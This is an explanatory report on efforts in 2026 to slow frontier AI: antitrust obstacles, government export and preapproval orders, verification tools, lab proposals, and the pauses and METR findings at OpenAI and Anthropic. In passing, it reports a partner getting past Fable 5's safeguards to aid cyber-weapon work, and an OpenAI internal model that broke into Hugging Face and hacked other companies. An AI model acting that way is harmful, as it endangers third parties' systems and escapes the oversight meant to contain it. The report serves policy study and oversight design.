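In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin work on safety assurances. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and recover three times their losses.

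Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. They write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives accepting it. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and they trace the coordination back to the July petition. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

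This is only one side's case, and its obvious weakness is that the executives welcomed a proposal but don't seem to have agreed publicly on a speed, a date or a model to delay. The most damaging evidence may be OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is probably harmless if they were working on shared tests, but much more serious if they were discussing how fast each would train its next model.

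An antitrust suit could discourage AI companies from cooperating even if it fails. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can both sue under federal antitrust law, so a friendly administration can't protect the companies from years of litigation.

### Ways to lower the legal risk

A company can request a **business review letter** by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would sue. The department can say that it intends to sue, say that it currently doesn't, or decline to answer. Several of the Chamber's experts liked this option. However, a favorable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't prevent others from suing. Felstead suggests that labs may also have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported in April that the department's antitrust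 chief was open to "creative solutions" but intended to keep cracking down on unlawful collaborations.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement. The old guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. The leading AI labs would probably fail both tests, so the old guidelines would not have helped them much.

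The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. It also lets ventures limit antitrust damages to the actual loss. The act would probably cover shared safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent, open to review and tied to specific safety triggers.

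**Congress could pass an exemption.** The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, based on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats, that would protect companies when they exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. Its wording would protect a conversation about a dangerous capability, but it's unclear whether it would protect a joint decision to stop training. Amodei's waiver for "safety conversations" has the same gap. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

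AI companies have little chance of getting an antitrust exemption soon. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

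Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve **voluntary agreements between companies** for national defense, which gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this only as a subject for further research. It might suit a slowdown better than the other options, but the president, who rejected the September calls for regulation, would have to approve it.

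The companies could also slow down in parallel, each deciding separately after seeing its rivals do so. In *Brooke Group*, a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described this kind of mutual adjustment as "not in itself unlawful". This is the only option that needs nothing from the government, but the companies would have to be careful about what they said. "We will slow down if you do" sounds a lot like an offer. It would be safer for a company to announce that it will stop when its own model reaches a certain capability, without mentioning its competitors. But the announcement is meant to reassure competitors that the company will show restraint, and this version would give them less reason to expect it.

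### Which kinds of restraint could last

Companies can probably sustain safety measures that no company could get ahead by skipping, such as shared tests, incident reports and fixes for insecure test environments. A company that skips them saves a little money but doesn't build its next model much sooner. Courts would probably accept most such projects under antitrust law's rule of reason. Companies could also keep embedded evaluators, at least those that want customers and investors to trust them.

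A single company could also realistically pause for a short time after a frightening incident or a failed test, as OpenAI did in July. The company fixes a problem that could hurt it, loses a few weeks and needs nobody's permission. Several leading companies might pause in parallel for a few months if each could see from evaluators' reports that the others had stopped. This arrangement would be fragile, because any of them could resume work without penalty and Meta or a Chinese developer might be catching up.

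A lasting limit on training, or on using AI to do AI research, needs government enforcement. Each company would have to give up the advance that could put it permanently ahead, and its rivals could barely observe whether it had. Even a company that sincerely wanted such a limit would have reason to fear that another would break it. Government permission would solve the antitrust problem, but companies would still have an incentive to cheat, and holdouts would remain outside the agreement. Enforcing the limit would therefore require inspectors with a right of entry, penalties larger than the gain from racing, and legal force over companies that never agreed to it. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction. By November, his principles for legislation included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier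 Essay*.

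## Whether governments could set the pace

A government can bind every company in its territory, including companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. By July 2026 the US government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours. It had no comparable power over training or internal research, and the methods for checking whether companies obeyed limits on either were only partly ready.

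### What a government can add

A government can supply the inspectors, penalties and legal force that an agreement among companies lacks. According to the experts Nolan cites, this is why the labs turned to Washington. The labs want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

A legal limit also avoids the antitrust problem. Only the US government can offer China something in return for restraint, such as a binding limit on American companies or easier access to chips.

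To slow an activity, the government needs legal authority over it and some way to measure it. The government had neither for AI research.

### The powers Washington had by July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the framework. The order also states that it does not authorize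 a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Ten days later the government forced two models off the market anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

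*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can repeat the test, whereas the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

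Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

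The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a license for a particular export and takes effect without public rulemaking. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, though nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

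Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" it. A person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code. Commerce could argue that a foreign company can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers. But the rules already exempt a program's object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputes that using a model through the cloud counts as a release.

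OpenAI limited its next model without receiving such an order. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

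OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed during its talks with the U.S. government. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the voluntary order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so it could not easily refuse a request from the same officials.

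The administration had still not released its framework for this system in the fall. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that this left it unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether a participating company could share its models with other governments. That would matter for an international effort to pace AI, because allied governments can't help judge models they aren't allowed to test.

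### Why control over releases is not control over research

The 30-day period in the June order is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model that a company keeps to itself. In a statement quoted by Nolan, OpenAI called one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release.

Export controls are an awkward tool for the same purpose. They restrict what foreigners receive, so a team of American citizens and permanent residents could keep training a model that the government had banned everyone else from using. The June order applied partly within Anthropic because it covered foreign employees. But Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safety problem. This could slow the safety research that the government wanted to allow more time for.

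Development evidently continued during the restrictions. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, when it announced Fable's return. According to Axios, OpenAI reported on 1 August that an internal version of Astra, its next model family, had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers were therefore already benefiting from a model that its customers could not use.

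Delaying a release could even widen this gap. The developer loses some revenue, which might slow its next training run, but it also gets more time as the only user of its best model. Both effects were probably small during the 13 days between the preview of GPT-5.6 and its public release. If the government held models back for a year, the public would see much slower progress, while research inside the companies might hardly change.

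### The tools for checking a slowdown

If Congress gave an agency authority over training and internal research, the agency would still need the "technical and governance tools" that the petition asked for but did not describe. The main proposals fall into four groups.

| Tool | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and locating chips | Large clusters, and chips that have moved to a forbidden place | What the chips are computing; smuggled chips and chips from factories outside the system | Sales and power records exist; reliable location checks need secure features in the chips |
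| Reporting large training runs | Runs above a set size | Small runs, secret runs and false reports | Companies could start reporting immediately; checking the reports without exposing secrets needs more research |
| Inspectors inside companies | Which models the staff use, failed safety tests and accidents | Work that staff hide or move to another site | Usable now in a company that cooperates; much harder between rival countries |
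| Limits on automated research | How much research AI systems are doing, if the records are honest | Research that looks like ordinary engineering, and small experiments | Least ready, because nobody has an agreed measure |

Chips are the natural place to start, since frontier training takes tens of thousands of them and very few factories can make them. An inspector's computer can locate a chip by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Someone hiding a chip could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself.

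Once inspectors know how many chips a company has, they can check its reported computing against an estimate of what those chips did. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, complete about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If the company reports using only 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for training and serving customers, it has to explain how it used the other third. Reporting requires no new technology. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it.

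An inspector can also repeat part of a reported run to check whether the description is true. If a company divides its record of a run into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50 of them, an inspector who repeats 60 pieces chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece, using 6% of the run's computation. This requires exactly reproducible computations and either access to the company's data and weights or a sealed computer that both sides trust. It would not detect runs on a secret cluster, because the company would keep no record of them for the inspector to check.

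An inspector can learn why a company ran an experiment more easily by asking its staff than by examining its machines. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes could also check, for example, which model was answering researchers' requests. Embedding evaluators would work less well between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing its methods. An international agreement would probably have to rely more on the monitored data centers and hardware checks that *The Closing Window* describes.

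Automated research worried the petition's signers most, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. A request to make code run faster would look much the same whether it was meant to improve a customer's app or the next training run. Inspectors could look at how much computing power goes to experiments, or how quickly new models improve, but both are only indirect evidence. OpenAI's June policy blueprint proposed strengthening the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The government might then know when to act, but the proposal would not give it the power to do so.

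Better algorithms weaken any limit based on computing power. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and that better methods cut this to a third each year. A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then delays the capability by only one year. After four years, the training would take less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the cluster described above could complete in about a day. A ceiling on training can also miss distillation, another shortcut.

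The government could lower the compute ceiling every year, but it would have to monitor more and smaller clusters over time, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. It could instead try to keep the better methods secret, but US courts allow orders that stop researchers from publishing only under very narrow conditions. A compute ceiling can therefore slow development for a while, but a longer slowdown would also need limits on the research itself, where verification is weakest.

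### The designs of Hassabis and Amodei

Two heads of frontier labs proposed government-backed systems in July. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which suggested a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency.

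Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that labs would at first submit models to the watchdog voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of deception and of hacking and biological capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis wanted the watchdog to start work before the end of the year. If dangers grew, it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

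Amodei had already asked in June for stronger powers that would let a government block a model's deployment if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, his mandatory tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to secure their whole development environment.

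On 27 July, Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* restated the case for testing. It proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. It also called for tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

The proposals are close enough that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes them as converging. Altman and Musk both praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. The main disagreement is over who should hold the authority. Hassabis favors a private body under federal supervision, which might recruit good engineers and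 start quickly. Amodei favors a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have a clearer right to punish a company that refused to cooperate.

Both plans rely mainly on a test before release, so they share the weakness of the June order. A lab could use a model for internal research long before submitting it. Amodei's test for automated research comes closest to addressing the petition's concern, but it would be more useful if a model had to pass it before working on its successor. Hassabis's plan explicitly includes a slowdown, but the published account doesn't specify what would trigger one or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

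### A lead for China

Sacks argued in August that an AI agency would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). This is the most serious objection to a slowdown imposed by the US government alone. A US agency could keep a Chinese model that failed its tests off the American market, but it could not stop the developer from training the model or publishing it elsewhere. Similarly, Amodei concedes that banning businesses from using an open-weight model does little to prevent an attack, because criminals who want to misuse the model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

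Amodei's reply is to keep China behind while the United States takes more care. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips of its own to overtake American developers, and that its models are within a few months of theirs because of distillation. If so, stricter controls on chips and distillation would give American companies more room to slow down. Kimi K3's performance suggests that they have little room at present, but it doesn't refute his argument, since he distinguishes catching up from overtaking. He also admits that smuggling is "rampant", so the controls he relies on are not working well.

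Some of the experts Nolan cites would prefer an agreement like those on nuclear weapons. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because an AI-assisted biological weapon would threaten China too. But it may be hard to persuade China to accept American inspectors while the United States is openly trying to deprive it of chips. The export controls could help secure a deal, but only if Washington were willing to relax them in return.

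Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This is plausible for the companies, because all the frontier developers that the Center for American Progress names are American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It is less plausible for verification, because the most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on Dutch machines. A system for tracking new chips would soon need other governments to take part. Still, two governments can negotiate faster than fifty, and they could bring in the others once they had agreed on the main limits.

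Governments also have limited time. Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. A treaty that took effect after that could limit only later models.

### Capture and delay

Critics of the labs, including Sacks, argue that stricter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release anything, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This suspicion is reasonable because Hassabis and Amodei both run companies that sell closed models, and the body Hassabis proposes would depend on industry funding. The body would also regularly update the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, so anyone who influenced the benchmarks could influence which competitors had to comply.

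Hassabis and Amodei have both tried to answer this. Hassabis would give independent members a majority on his proposed board, and Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely. These safeguards would protect a university or a small start-up more than a company that had just reached the frontier and had to pay for the same safety work as Google.

Sacks also predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. The delays in June and July were short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, and Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks. But the commerce and treasury secretaries personally took part in OpenAI's talks, and cabinet members can't negotiate the release of every model. An agency with enough staff and a fixed deadline might be faster.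 People who want a slower pace want some delay, but a queue for testing would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

### Concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to a few institutions controlling AI. Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reported. He saw wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments. Huang argued on 24 July that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools.

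An open letter signed by Nvidia and more than 200 other companies develops the argument. Willison quotes its warning that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Many researchers can look for flaws in an open model and build safeguards. Hugging Face's reliance on an open model during the breach gives this some support.

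Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted each model tested before its release to determine how dangerous it is. The two sides may each be right about a different field. A software company can install a fix within hours of finding a flaw, which gives defenders a chance they don't have against a new virus.

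Meta and Nvidia have commercial reasons for their position, since Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI and Meta was trailing the leading labs. But their objection is stronger against some kinds of government control than others. Keeping the best models from the public concentrates power in the companies that own them, while the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for internal research could make power less concentrated. The remaining danger is that the government would learn a great deal about the country's most powerful technology and could decide when to stop its development.

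### Political misuse

The events of June made this danger look less hypothetical. The Pentagon had been trying since February to have Anthropic labeled a "supply chain risk", and the two were still fighting in court when the export order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein describes a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and a clash of personalities, and mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

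Two weeks later, however, officials restricted GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that they had singled out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was legitimate. Under secret rules, it argues, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

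Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a wider pattern of governing through broad executive discretion. Supporters of government control mostly respond that Congress should limit that discretion. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic lost access to its own best models but still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe ones through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

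Such a law would make abuse easier to detect and challenge, but it would work best for decisions about a single finished model. A court can assess whether a model helps people break into computers, because both sides can run it and show the results. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether the whole field is moving too fast, and would probably defer to the government's experts. If Congress wants to limit the pace of research without giving the president that much discretion, it will need to write a numerical limit into law that applies to every company, and update it as algorithms improve.

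## What OpenAI and Anthropic did on their own after July 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks. No law required this, and each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Both continued research on better models, and measurements published in November suggest that they were improving their models much faster than in earlier years.

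### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. This was probably the pause that Altman had described on the podcast in July. Reports that month differed over whether OpenAI had paused training or testing of the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Both can be true if OpenAI stopped all work on that model but continued with the others, which would also fit its disclosure that it had paused some of its training.

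Other work does seem to have continued, since OpenAI reported new mathematical results from its internal version of Astra on 1 August.

The pause is weak evidence that companies will slow down voluntarily. OpenAI needed a more secure test environment before it could safely continue with a model that had just hacked other companies, and it would have needed one even if nobody had proposed pacing. It paused only part of its training for two weeks, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of which runs had stopped. No rival is known to have paused in response.

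### Altman's position in September

In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other labs, though some of them might not agree. In mid-September he replied to Amodei's first essay on pacing, saying that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping.

In July, according to Axios' unnamed source, he had wanted the government to make the decisions, but by September he thought the companies could begin without a new law. AFP's word "voluntarily" was a poor description of his July remarks but fits his September ones better. Coordination among the labs is the arrangement most likely to look like the collusion he had warned about, and subscribers sued the companies over it within days.

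It changed much less about what OpenAI would give up. Altman said work could start without legislation on safety assurances, presumably ways for a company to show that its models are under control. A company can do much of that work while training at full speed. He still gave no date or speed for a slowdown and named no model that OpenAI would hold back. Because the slowdown depended on other labs agreeing, OpenAI would not have to slow down if they refused.

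### Evaluators and measurements at Anthropic

In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to one step it could take alone, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Five days later the company proposed ways to measure its own pace (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gave a snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Evaluators from several organizations were to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

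A government could later use compute figures of this kind to enforce the minimum shares that the AI Futures Project proposed.

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Neither the evaluators nor the measurements stopped any work, but they make a slowdown easier to check if somebody decides on one. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures to change if the companies coordinated on pacing.

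### METR's findings at Anthropic

Staff from the evaluation institute METR were already working at Anthropic when Amodei's September essay appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

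METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

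The estimate depends quite heavily on how METR ran the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of its apparent acceleration is not real. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would mean that the industry-wide figure is the less reliable one. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it may not extend to messier work.

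METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its model Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. The argument fails once internal models are included, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone who wants to check a company's promise to slow down will therefore need to see its unreleased models.

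METR saw those models' scores but could publish only part of what it learned. It writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Under the terms of its access, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it, and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

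Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public report is fairly good evidence of a substantial speed-up, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up was exactly twofold.

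Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate reason, particularly for someone who wants the industry to slow down. It could also justify hiding nearly everything rivals would need to trust each other, because the best evidence of how fast a company is progressing tends to reveal its methods. Embedded evaluators can report conclusions without revealing those secrets, but METR's experience suggests that readers then have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

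The outside review also affected a judgment Anthropic had reserved for itself, which was whether it had met the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in the July 2026 version of its safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

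METR had a related disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On both occasions, outsiders thought a warning point had arrived sooner than Anthropic did. Because Anthropic decides when its own promises take effect, it could act on them late even if it is honest.

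### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had restricted its work in several ways. The table compares these restrictions with OpenAI's pause.

| Step | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pause | Some training | Two weeks | Other training, and use of internal models | OpenAI, which disclosed the pause itself |
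| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Research on better methods | Anthropic, and any evaluators with access to its training plans |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Sales of existing models | Anyone, since customers would notice a release |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | Research with older models | Anthropic, and any evaluators who can see which models staff use |

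News reports tended to merge these steps. The six-week delay was in training, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a pause in the model's release. The delay will presumably postpone the release too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a separate decision to pause general releases, which was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

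Anthropic delayed training because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment than it could then achieve, and better protection against theft of their weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay has a purpose and a review date, which OpenAI's July remarks about pacing lacked. But Anthropic sets the standard and will decide whether it has met it.

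In recent months the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. One reader, replying to StanislavKrym (2026) under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argued that these transfers were a sacrifice that made the announcement more than a delay. The reader has a point, because extra time reduces risk only if people use it for safety work. It will be easier to judge how many stay in their new jobs after January.

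No rival is known to have matched the training delay or the waiting period by early December.

### How much time the steps bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that in the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

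The difference exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the run that starts in January may produce a stronger model than the November run would have. The company would then recover much of the time it gave up.

Lifland and Amodei also judge the delay by different measures. Amodei compares it with the gap between Anthropic and its competitors, and by that measure the company risked a good part of any lead it had. Lifland is concerned with when dangerous AI will arrive. A delay can hurt the company that makes it and still do almost nothing for everyone else, which is why it is so hard for one company to solve the competition problem by setting an example.

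METR's estimate leads to a similar conclusion. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its old rate but stops all progress for six weeks of the year, its average rate for the year would still be about 1.8 times the old one. It would have to stop for six months to bring the average back to the old rate.

The 14-day waiting period looks more promising. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These estimates assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland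 stresses that all the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

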